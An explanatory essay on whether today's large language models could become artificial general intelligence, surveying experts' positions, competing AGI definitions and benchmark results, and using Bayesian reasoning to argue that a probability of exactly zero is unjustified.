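# Could today's large language models become artificial general intelligence? How to judge the claim that the probability is zero

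## Language models, general intelligence and the claim that one can never become the other

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train to predict text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all built on LLMs. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that would match people across the whole range of cognitive work, from bookkeeping to research mathematics. Well-informed people disagree to an unusual degree about whether LLMs could become AGI. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, says they never will, while Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, says it is settled that they can.

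### How a language model works

Before an LLM processes any text, software cuts the text into tokens, which can be common words, fragments of rarer words or punctuation marks. "Unbelievable" might become "un", "believ" and "able". Every token comes from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand entries. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris" and spreads the rest over the other tokens. The software then picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Researchers call a model *autoregressive* when each output is fed back as input.

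The first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model works through an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet and books, and predicts the next token at each position. An algorithm compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that set the strength of the connections in the network) so that this token would have received a slightly higher probability. Training thus lowers the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The exponential of that average is the perplexity, which is easier to interpret. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Although perplexity measures only next-token prediction, OpenAI described it in November 2026 as its closest approximation of a model's IQ and proposed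 using it, alongside other evaluations, to set safety thresholds, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Much of the dispute between the two camps is about whether better text prediction will keep producing broader ability.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes the attempts that score well more likely. According to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, people at first supplied the scores by marking the answers they liked, but developers now increasingly set tasks whose answers a program can check, such as code that has to pass tests or a mathematical proof. The article attributes much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use to this method, though it notes that most of what the models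 know still comes from pretraining.

Models trained in this way usually write out their reasoning before they answer. This helps because a network can perform only a limited amount of computation for each token. By writing down intermediate results and reading them back as input, a model can extend its work on a single problem over thousands of tokens. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini (2025) lists limited depth of computation as one of the supposed barriers for LLMs that written-out reasoning has already partly removed.

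A model's parameters stop changing when training ends. After that, anything specific to a conversation has to fit into the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can take as input at one time. The window holds the user's request, any documents and the model's own earlier output. Text outside it has no effect on the next token. If a chatbot seems to remember last week's conversation, that is generally because software saved notes and added them to the window.

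The software around the model is called the harness. When an LLM repairs a computer program, the model writes a command as text, and the harness executes it, copies the result into the context window and calls the model again, perhaps hundreds of times. This lets a network that can only emit tokens search the web, run experiments and operate other programs. Brockman stressed the harness's importance in an April 2026 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. He said that over the past couple of years, a system's usefulness had come to depend not only on the model but also on how it gets its context and what actions it can take.

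### What people mean by "scaling" and "AGI"

Scaling means improving a model with more computation, more data or more parameters while keeping much the same method. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and its successor GPT-3 had 175 billion. Carlini estimates that training GPT-2, the most expensive language model of 2019, cost a few tens of thousands of dollars, and that the largest training runs five years later cost a few tens of millions. The boundary between scaling and a new method is blurry. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers began as a new method, and companies have since scaled it too. Sceptics and optimists can therefore disagree about whether it proves that size was not enough or counts as more scaling.

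"AGI" is an even looser term. OpenAI defines it as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defines it as a system with every cognitive capability that people have, up to the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. LeCun avoids the term and speaks of "human-level intelligence". A system could meet OpenAI's definition without meeting Hassabis's, so some apparent disagreements about AGI are about what the word means.

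### Who claims what

LeCun's position is the most categorical. In January 2025, as chief AI scientist at Meta, he told an audience in Las Vegas that there was "absolutely no way" for autoregressive LLMs of the type known today to reach human intelligence (PYMNTS, *Meta Chief AI Scientist Slams Quest for Human-Level Intelligence*). A year later, at Davos, he said they would "never" get there (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). In an April 2026 lecture, he dismissed the industry's bet on LLMs reaching human level as "complete BS" (Brown University, 2026, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*), and in July he still called them a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). His main reason is that they lack a world model, an internal representation that predicts how a situation will change, including after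 an action.

He thinks human-level machines are possible but need a different design. Even on the most hopeful view, he expects that within five years people will only be confident that they are on a good path. His verdict on LLMs varies slightly with his wording. The newsletter Transformer quotes him, before he left Meta, denying that "just" scaling LLMs would be enough, which leaves room for an LLM with something added. At Davos he ruled out both training LLMs and training on text only. Ruling out text-only training excludes less than it seems to, because leading models no longer take in only text. Brockman counts speech and image generation as part of the same GPT line of models that he expects to reach AGI, so the two men are partly talking about different things.

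In 2024, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists known for criticizing exaggerated claims about AI, saw "virtually no chance" that scaling alone would lead to AGI. This is more guarded than saying the probability is zero, because it allows for a small chance and applies only to scaling by itself. They added that nobody could predict exactly how far scaling would go.

Others say that today's models lack something, but not that it is out of reach. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI whose work in 2012 did much to show the power of large networks, describes the years from 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and the present as a return to research, "just with big computers". He attaches no probability to this. At Davos, Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" AGI, named continual learning and better long-term memory among the gaps, and guessed that one or two breakthroughs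 might still be necessary. He also gave a 50% chance of AGI within the decade, though not through models built exactly like today's. In a later podcast, cited by the newsletter Transformer, he said existing techniques might scale up to AGI "with some innovation" and gave a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. Kahn groups him with LeCun as denying that LLMs lead to human-level intelligence, but Hassabis's later figures, at least, are far from LeCun's position.

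Nicholas Carlini, a machine-learning researcher, argues for "very wide error bars". In March 2025 he wrote that he would not be surprised if language models surpassed human experts at most economically useful cognitive tasks within three to five years. He also would not be surprised if the models were only cheaper and somewhat better after five years. He expected something between the two. He suspects that a fundamental obstacle will stop the growth at some point, but admits that he has no idea what it would be. He had already been wrong about language models once, having regarded them as toys until about 2021.

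The leaders of AI companies are far more confident. Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI had "definitively answered" how far text models can go, and that the answer was AGI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told TIME in August 2026 that the company would have a system he would consider AGI before the end of the year, according to Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026). By 1 December he was predicting that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing known to humanity and that progress would speed up again in 2027, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that "superintelligence is arriving" and that what models still lack is "no longer intelligence" but plumbing, experimentation and know-how in particular fields, as quoted in TheWrap's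 *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He was responding to an Anthropic employee's claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, with the help of Claude. Nobody had yet checked the proof when Giella (2026) reported on it the next day in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, so it lends Wang's statement little support for now.

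Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at Davos that AI would reach "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two years. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports his more specific and more modest statement of 30 November that AI models cannot yet build their successors without human help, but may be able to "in the near future".

Some sceptical claims about LLMs have little to do with each other, though newspapers tend to present them as one side of a dispute between believers and sceptics. "LLMs cannot become AGI" is a claim about every possible future. "It is very unlikely" allows for exceptions. "It is unlikely by 2030" is compatible with near certainty that it happens by 2050. "It is unlikely without new ideas" depends on how hard the ideas are to find, and on whether an LLM that incorporates them is still an LLM. Evidence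 can support one of these claims without supporting the others. For example, if Altman's deadline passes without AGI, that counts against his forecast but is almost no evidence for LeCun's "never".

### Credence, odds and conditional probability

A few terms from probability theory make these differences easier to discuss. The numbers in the examples are invented unless a source is given.

A *credence* is a person's degree of belief in a statement, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.3 that LLMs will become AGI by 2040 would consider 30 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays one dollar if they do. The statement needs a date, because a credence that LLMs will become AGI by 2040 can't be higher than a credence that they ever will. Not every percentage is a credence. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, told TIME that the company had covered about 80% of the way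 to AGI. That figure is an estimate of progress, and Infobae points out that no scale exists for measuring it. Someone could accept the estimate and still think the remaining 20% is unreachable.

*Odds* express the same belief as a ratio of the probability that something happens to the probability that it does not. A credence of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4. Odds are most useful for small probabilities. In conversation, people might call both 1% and 0.1% "virtually no chance", but anyone betting would notice the difference between odds of 1 to 99 and 1 to 999.

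A *conditional probability* is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true. Suppose that AGI requires a big idea which LLMs as now built do not contain. On that assumption, the probability that they become AGI without it is 0. Suppose instead that no such idea is necessary, and that in this case the probability of success by 2040 is 0.6. To get a single number, one weights each case by its own probability. With Hassabis's rough 50% for the missing ideas, the calculation is

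0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

A person can therefore agree with LeCun about what would follow if a vital ingredient were missing and still put the probability at 30%. To conclude "never", as LeCun does, they must also be sure that the ingredient is missing and that developers will not add it to something that still counts as an LLM.

### Who stands to gain

Almost everyone quoted above has a financial or career interest in the answer. LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to found AMI Labs, where he is executive chairman, and the company has raised over $1 billion to build the world models that he says LLMs lack. David Silver, who led reinforcement-learning research at DeepMind, raised a similar sum in April 2026 for a company that aims to use no human data. Sutskever co-founded the start-up Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Such companies would find it very hard to attract investors if few people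 believed that LLMs will soon reach their limit.

The incentives on the other side are larger. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that OpenAI will probably follow in 2027. Brockman made his statement about text models while explaining why OpenAI had given up video generation to concentrate its computing power on them, so it would have been strange for him to express doubt. Warnings that AI is becoming dangerously capable may also make the product look impressive, though LeCun disagrees. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he calls talk of AI killing everyone the worst marketing campaign imaginable.

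Carlini disclosed in his essay that he would join Anthropic the following week, and said that he had no inside information. The job gave him a reason to speak well of the technology, but he gave as much room to the possibility of a plateau as to that of a breakthrough. LeCun was already saying "absolutely no way" while he worked for Meta, which was spending tens of billions of dollars on data centres for LLMs, and he says the view made him unpopular there. It is therefore more plausible that his opinion led to his new company than that the company led to his opinion. Retracting that opinion would be harder now that investors have put in a billion dollars.

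## Stating the question so that it could be settled

Nobody could settle a bet on "LLMs will never become AGI", because it leaves open which systems it covers, how capable they would have to be and who would decide. In September 2026 these gaps caused a public quarrel. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Brockman welcomed people to the AGI era. Three days later Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society observed in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Their critics mostly accepted the same test scores but concluded that AGI had not arrived.

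The question also needs a deadline. Without one, a single success would refute LeCun's "never", but no number of years without a success would prove him right. With a deadline of 2035, either side could turn out to be wrong.

### Four things "today's LLMs" could mean

Taken literally, "today's LLMs" are the trained models that exist now, with their current parameters. Showing that a model already in use passes the threshold would prove the claim that they can be AGI. If AGI has to include lasting learning, a sceptic may be nearly right to give this no chance, because a model with frozen parameters can only consult its notes, while a person usually gets better at a job over several months. But a probability of exactly zero is too strong, because people keep discovering that a model can do more than its first tests showed. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness,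 not the model*, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, but cleared every level in a harness that Nvidia had built.

People who argue about scaling usually have in mind a larger model made by the same recipe. Success would be a model that passes after its developers changed only the amounts of computation, data and parameters. Narayanan and Kapoor gave this case "virtually no chance". The larger model's parameters would still be fixed after training, so the argument from lasting learning still has some force. But it is weaker here, because a more capable model with a longer context window might have less to learn on the job, and nobody knows how much less. A bet on this reading needs the recipe written down first, because otherwise the parties will end up arguing about whether some new form of reinforcement learning was part of it.

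A successor with a modified recipe might go on learning after its release. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) mentions one possible design, an added module that continually adjusts the model's weights to take in new experience. Success would mean that a model recognizably descended from today's passes with the help of such an addition. This case would also include the one or two breakthroughs that Hassabis thinks may be missing. A sceptic who gives it a probability of zero could believe that no addition will ever be enough, which is a bold prediction about research nobody has done yet. Or he could say that any model with a sufficient addition would no longer be an LLM, which would make him right by definition but tell us nothing about what developers can build.

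In the broadest version of the question, an LLM is one part of a system that also has tools, a stored memory and perhaps a separate planner, and the system must pass as a whole. Putting the probability at zero is overconfident here, because it means that nobody will ever build an AGI with an LLM in it. Lists of what LLMs lack do not support that claim, because another component could supply what is missing. LeCun wants machines to plan with a world model, as Currin (2024) reported in *Meta’s Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*, but such a machine might still use an LLM to talk. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticized LLMs for years, comes close to accepting this. In Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), he doubts that LLMs will ever deliver the promised revolution but thinks they may lay the foundation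 for an AGI that does.

Optimists can also abuse the wide reading. If an LLM only translated users' requests into commands for a very different kind of planner, it would be misleading to say that LLMs had become AGI. To check for this, judges could replace the LLM with a much older and weaker one. If the system still qualifies as AGI, the original LLM was not what made it general.

The probability of AGI can't fall as the subject widens, as long as each subject includes the narrower ones. To use invented numbers, someone could consistently give 0.01 to existing models, 0.1 to larger ones, 0.35 to modified successors and 0.6 to systems with an LLM at their centre. A newspaper could present this person as a sceptic or a believer, depending on which figure it printed.

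### Whether a model with reinforcement learning, tools and memory is still an LLM

Whether a leading chatbot counts as a large language model depends on the definition. Its network still produces one token at a time, but it was only partly trained to predict text. Reinforcement learning also rewarded it for solving tasks, whether or not its tokens were the ones a human writer would have chosen. If an LLM is a network trained only to predict text, no leading chatbot is one, and a proof that such networks cannot become AGI would not automatically apply to anything that OpenAI or Anthropic now sells. A looser definition, which counts any system containing a pretrained text predictor, includes almost every serious candidate for AGI.

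Because nobody has agreed on a definition, both camps can claim the same success. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, an analysis by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs ARC-AGI-3, describes the notes that Astra kept while it played. Astra recorded objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in a compact algebraic shorthand that it had made up. Marcus has campaigned for nearly a decade for symbolic world models, which represent a situation through explicit symbols and rules. In a post quoted in gleem's forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, he called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product creates and manipulates such models. An optimist can reply that these symbols were tokens written by an LLM without a separate symbolic module, so training had produced what Marcus said was missing.

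Both descriptions fit the facts. In a more elaborate harness, Astra could also run code. ARC Prize reports that, for a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find paths, then one with the rules of combat, and then one that modelled the moving patrols. Ordinary software did part of the work in that case, so it is more natural to call the whole a system with an LLM in it. The two camps disagree about what deserves the credit. A forecaster can avoid the argument by saying in advance whether an LLM that writes and runs its own symbolic tools counts. Counting it seems reasonable, since the LLM decides which tools to make.

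### What the definitions of AGI demand

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", proposed by Morris and colleagues in 2023, grade a system by what it can do, regardless of how it does it. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarizes the scale. An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "Expert" system the 90th, and a "Virtuoso" system the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. On this scale, the general-purpose systems of about 2024 were only Emerging. The scale also rates performance separately from breadth, so AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, counts as a narrow Virtuoso.

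It is hard to say which grade the best current models deserve. 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, an article on the Chinese site Huxiu, compares Astra's results on several benchmarks. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. It scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which consists of complex professional tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which is closer to real office procedures. These results suggest that Astra is much better at problems with clear rules than at long, vaguely specified work. But a benchmark percentage is not a percentile of human skill. Without scores from skilled adults on the same tasks, we can't tell whether 41.4% is above their median or far below it. Google DeepMind tried to make measurement more precise with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which proposes a taxonomy of the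 human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

For Hendrycks and colleagues, an AI counts as AGI once its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from more than a century of test data. The list has ten domains:

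- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing new long-term memories
- retrieving stored knowledge
- vision
- hearing
- speed

Each domain contributes up to 10 percentage points, and a total of 100% means AGI. People can grade the tasks by hand, which makes the test harder to game than a fixed dataset, but graders may disagree.

GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but 7 out of 10 for reasoning and 4 out of 10 for vision. Both models scored zero for storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues list no score for any later model on the project's website, so 57% is a poor guide to where the best systems stand now.

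The total can mislead, as its inventors admit. A system could score 90% and still be unable to remember anything from yesterday. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights because points for speed can make up for a complete lack of lasting memory. The objection is sound for scores below 100%, but it does not affect the threshold itself, because a system can reach 100% only by passing in every domain.

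It is harder to decide whether saved notes count as memory. One test question requires the system to summarize the ending of a draft novel that the user showed it the day before. A model with frozen parameters could answer if the harness had stored the draft and put it back into the context window. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that long context windows use a lot of computing and fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context, and that database lookup does not replace learning. If graders accept their view, no model with frozen parameters can score above 90%, however large it is. If graders look only at the answers, it might reach 100%. Until someone settles which rule applies, the same system could meet the definition or fall short of it.

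The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about AI, asks about jobs instead of mental abilities. Its standard, from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, requires a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of each occupation's economically useful non-physical tasks, measured against human performance in 2025, and cost at most five times as much as the human labour. The institute asks whether more than half of its panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists.

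This is a very high bar. A system that surpassed most accountants, programmers and lawyers but did worse than the best interpreters would fail. Yet the standard would not require lasting memory if a system could do all the work without it. A footnote in the institute's summary describes the standard differently, as beating "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks", which is stricter about which humans the system must beat but looser about the range of tasks.

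François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, rejects skill as the measure of intelligence. In 2019 he argued that enough training data can make a system skilled at almost any task, so intelligence should be judged by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. (He has also argued that LLMs generalize poorly beyond their training data.) ARC Prize, a foundation he co-founded, therefore defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. No finite test can check every such skill, so the foundation uses its benchmarks to look for remaining gaps between people and machines, and makes a new benchmark when a gap closes.

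Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts, needs criteria that strangers can check years later. Its question about the first general AI system requires a single system to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which expert judges try to tell it apart from people. The system must also do well on exam questions from many subjects and on programming problems, and assemble a model car with a robot. The robot requirement is unusual. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out motor skills, and the Forecasting Research Institute counts only non-physical work. An LLM could therefore replace every office worker and still not meet Metaculus's criteria, because it couldn't assemble the car.

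### The claim that AGI has already arrived

In early 2026 four academics, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued in *Nature* that current AI already has human-level intelligence. Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that they had discussed the question for a year across philosophy, linguistics and computer science. They start from Turing's 1950 paper and argue that he would have accepted current systems as intelligent. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that machines already have general intelligence "by reasonable standards", if one makes fair comparisons and avoids a bias towards the human form of intelligence.

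*Turing cycles* (2026) objects that they slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". The difference matters because the second, established term usually implies a comparison with the whole range of human ability. A system can be intelligent about many kinds of problem and still fall well short of people on others.

The other reply disputes the evidence. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that success on benchmarks does not establish the flexibility and reliability that "AGI" originally stood for. They describe a study in which people and LLMs judged the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident answers. The three critics conclude that similar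 outputs can come from different processes, so behaviour alone cannot show general intelligence.

That conclusion goes further than their example supports, because misplaced confidence is itself a behaviour, and a test that penalized it would detect the difference without any theory of what goes on inside the system. Some of their other evidence is out of date. Their figures on how few workplace tasks AI can do come from 2023 studies, and their remark that models struggle with long tasks is now weaker, at least for software. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that in May 2026 the measurement organization METR found that Anthropic's Mythos model could complete software tasks that take a human expert about three hours with 80% success. Their central point still holds, that it is easier to show that a system does well on many tests than to show that it can do whatever a person can.

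Huang's claims illustrate the problem with letting each speaker define AGI. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him whether AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of one billion dollars. Huang said that AGI in this sense had been achieved, and added that Fridman had not required the company to keep its value. Few researchers accept such a definition. In September, according to Fortune (2026), Huang again declared that AGI had arrived, this time because of Astra, a model OpenAI had trained on Nvidia's chips. Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive.

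The technical case for Astra rested on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Earlier models had almost completely failed. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. ARC Prize ran Astra in two harnesses, which produced very different scores. Astra reached 62.7% in the Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same minimal interface and leaves the model to decide which notes to carry forward. It reached 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features designed by OpenAI to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

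The harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning. With the reasoning setting at "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but The Next Web points out that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% in that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

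OpenAI had argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) that tests should let a model keep its reasoning and condense its context. This is sensible for measuring what customers can do with the product, but a common interface is better for comparing companies' models. ARC Prize now publishes both figures, though it thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness. For the question about LLMs, 62.7% is the better measure of what the model can do with little help, while 99.9% measures a system with an LLM at its centre. Even the lower score was achieved with a harness, which gives the model its own notes back.

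Astra also learned the games quickly. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions taken by those who finished it. In the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels. This comes close to meeting Chollet's definition, within one family of puzzles. However, the count excludes everything the model learned in training, and the games have fixed rules and clear goals. When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It later praised Astra as a marked advance but declined to call it AGI. The computer scientist Toby Walsh told Information Age that the benchmark measures only a specific part of AGI and that there will probably never be a single test for the whole.

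Marcus objected that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes this and accuses Marcus of being vague himself. Marcus co-authored *A Definition of AGI*, but in the debate about Astra he relied on ten requirements from a bet, and Forrester thinks several of them describe something closer to superintelligence. The complaint is partly fair, since a critic who changes the threshold after each success can never be wrong, but it does not support Huang's claim. Nobody has published a 100% score for Astra under the definition Marcus signed, so he could have rejected the claim without the list from the bet. Hassabis, whose company devised the Levels, also still places AGI in the future, in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*.

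### The readings against the definitions, and one complete question

The table combines the four subjects with five thresholds. Its entries are judgements about where each combination stands and what success would take.

| Threshold | Models that exist now | Same recipe, larger | Modified recipe | System with an LLM in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI, "Competent" | Disputed: superb at mathematics, unreliable at office work | Office work would have to improve with size | Possible: the method does not affect the grade | Possible: judges grade the whole system |
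| Hendrycks and colleagues, 100% | Out of reach unless saved notes count as memory | Out of reach unless saved notes count as memory | Possible if the model keeps learning | Depends on whether an outside memory counts |
| Forecasting Research Institute, all non-physical occupations | Nobody has shown it | A long context would have to replace learning on the job | Possible, if the running costs are low enough | Possible, if the running costs are low enough |
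| ARC Prize, any human skill, learned as efficiently | Impressive on one family of games | Fast learning would have to extend to open-ended work | Fast learning would have to extend to open-ended work | Near-perfect on the same games, unproven elsewhere |
| Metaculus, including the model car | Out of reach without a robot | Out of reach without a robot | Possible if the model learns to control a robot | Possible with a robot attached |

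A sceptic can defend a probability near zero in several of the cells on the left, but the question is at least open in every cell on the right. Someone who says "zero" without naming a cell is applying confidence from the left-hand side to the whole table.

A complete question might read as follows:

> Before 1 January 2036, will a commercially available AI system, with an LLM making most of its decisions, outperform the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 in every primarily non-physical occupation? To count, the system must do better on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour.

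The question uses the Forecasting Research Institute's threshold. An LLM here means a neural network whose first and largest stage of training was predicting the next token. It may also use reinforcement learning, images and sound, and its parameters may change after release. The system around it may include tools, stored notes and other components. To check that the system depends on the LLM, the judges replace the LLM with a model released before 2024, and the answer is "yes" only if the system then fails. A sceptic and an optimist together choose the 15 judges before the bet begins. In January 2036 the judges examine blind trials in a random sample of occupations and decide by majority.

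These choices are debatable, and some matter a great deal. Replacing "every occupation" with "most economically valuable work" would bring the question close to OpenAI's definition of AGI and should raise almost anyone's probability. Requiring frozen parameters should lower it. Removing the deadline would make the question match LeCun's claim of "never", but the judges would then have no date on which they could rule in his favour.

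## What a probability of zero commits you to

Suppose a sceptic accepts the question about 2036 and gives "yes" a probability of exactly zero. In conversation this hardly differs from one in a thousand, but a sceptic who starts at zero can't gradually change their mind as evidence comes in, as they could if they started at one in a thousand.

### Why evidence cannot move a zero

Bayes' theorem gives the credence a person should have after learning something new. Let H be the hypothesis that the answer will be "yes", and E a piece of evidence, such as a model's victory over good accountants in a blind trial. Then

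P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

P(H), the *prior*, is the credence in H before the evidence, and P(H | E), the *posterior*, is the credence after it. P(E | H) is the probability of seeing the evidence if H is true. If the prior is zero, the posterior is zero however large P(E | H) is. That posterior then becomes the prior for the next piece of evidence, so the next posterior is also zero.

Unlike a prior of zero, a small prior can rise substantially with evidence. Updating on evidence means multiplying the odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if H is true than if H is false. A prior of 1 in 1,000 means odds of 1 to 999. Suppose, as an invented example, that three independent findings are each ten times more likely if H is true. The first raises the odds to 10 to 999, a credence of about 1%. The second raises them to 100 to 999, about 9%,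 and the third to 1,000 to 999, just over 50%.

"Independent" here means that someone who already knew whether H was true would learn nothing about one finding from the others. Three high scores by one model on similar puzzles would not qualify. If the second and third findings only repeated the first, the credence should stop near 1%.

*0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities* (Yudkowsky, 2008) puts the same arithmetic on a logarithmic scale, so that evidence adds instead of multiplying. The scale is in decibels, defined as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds. A probability of 0.0001 is about −40 decibels. Evidence that is 100 times more likely if the statement is true than if it is false adds 20 decibels, which raises the total to −20, or a probability of about 1%. One in a thousand is about −30 decibels and one in a million is about −60, but zero is minus infinity, so no finite amount of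 evidence can raise it.

Each failure of an LLM may lower the probability that someone assigns to an LLM becoming AGI, but no finite number of failures can lower it to zero if success could still follow them. A sceptic who says that years of watching chatbots make silly mistakes have brought his probability to zero has therefore either miscalculated or started at zero.

The derivation has one gap, because it divides by P(E) and so works only when P(E) is above zero. A sceptic who gives H a probability of zero must also give zero to any event that would establish H, such as a correct verdict by the judges that a system has passed. If that event happens anyway, the formula gives 0 divided by 0, which is undefined, so it can't determine what the sceptic should then believe. Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, points out that other accounts of conditional probability cover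 this case. Karl Popper's account, for instance, treats conditional probabilities as basic, so a person can have a definite view about what to believe after an event they had given a probability of zero.

On such an account, a probability of zero can rise, but only after evidence that also had a probability of zero. This helps the sceptic little. Suppose he gives some chance, however small, to a model one day learning a new job over six months. Seeing one do it must then leave his probability for artificial general intelligence at exactly zero. The same is true of any other partial success he gave some chance, however impressive it is.

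### Cromwell's rule and its exception

The statistician Dennis Lindley thought it unreasonably rigid to hold out against all possible evidence. His *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics* (1980) proposes an extra requirement that when a quantity can take only finitely many values, as with the answer to a yes-or-no question, none of them should get a probability of zero. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's advice to the Church of Scotland to remember that it might be wrong. According to Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law*, Cromwell gave this advice in a 1650 letter trying to talk the Church out of supporting Charles II.

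Lindley's example shows how someone can assign a probability of zero without stating it. A scientist watches a sequence of ones and zeros and assumes that it behaves like tosses of a fair coin. After 100 zeros in a row, he still gives the next digit a probability of ½ of being a one. His probabilities are consistent with each other, but a colleague would call him unscientific. By assuming a fair coin, he gave every bias a probability of zero. A second scientist allows for every possible bias and learns quickly from the 100 zeros. But when the digits strictly alternate, she also gives the next digit a probability of ½ of being a one, although the pattern makes it obvious what comes next. She gave a probability of zero to the idea that each digit depends on the one before. Lindley advised using a simple model for as long as it works and being ready to drop it when the data look wrong.

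People who say the probability is zero for LLMs usually infer it from an assumption, for instance that a network trained on next-token prediction can only recombine what it has read. That inference justifies a probability of zero only if they are completely certain of the assumption.

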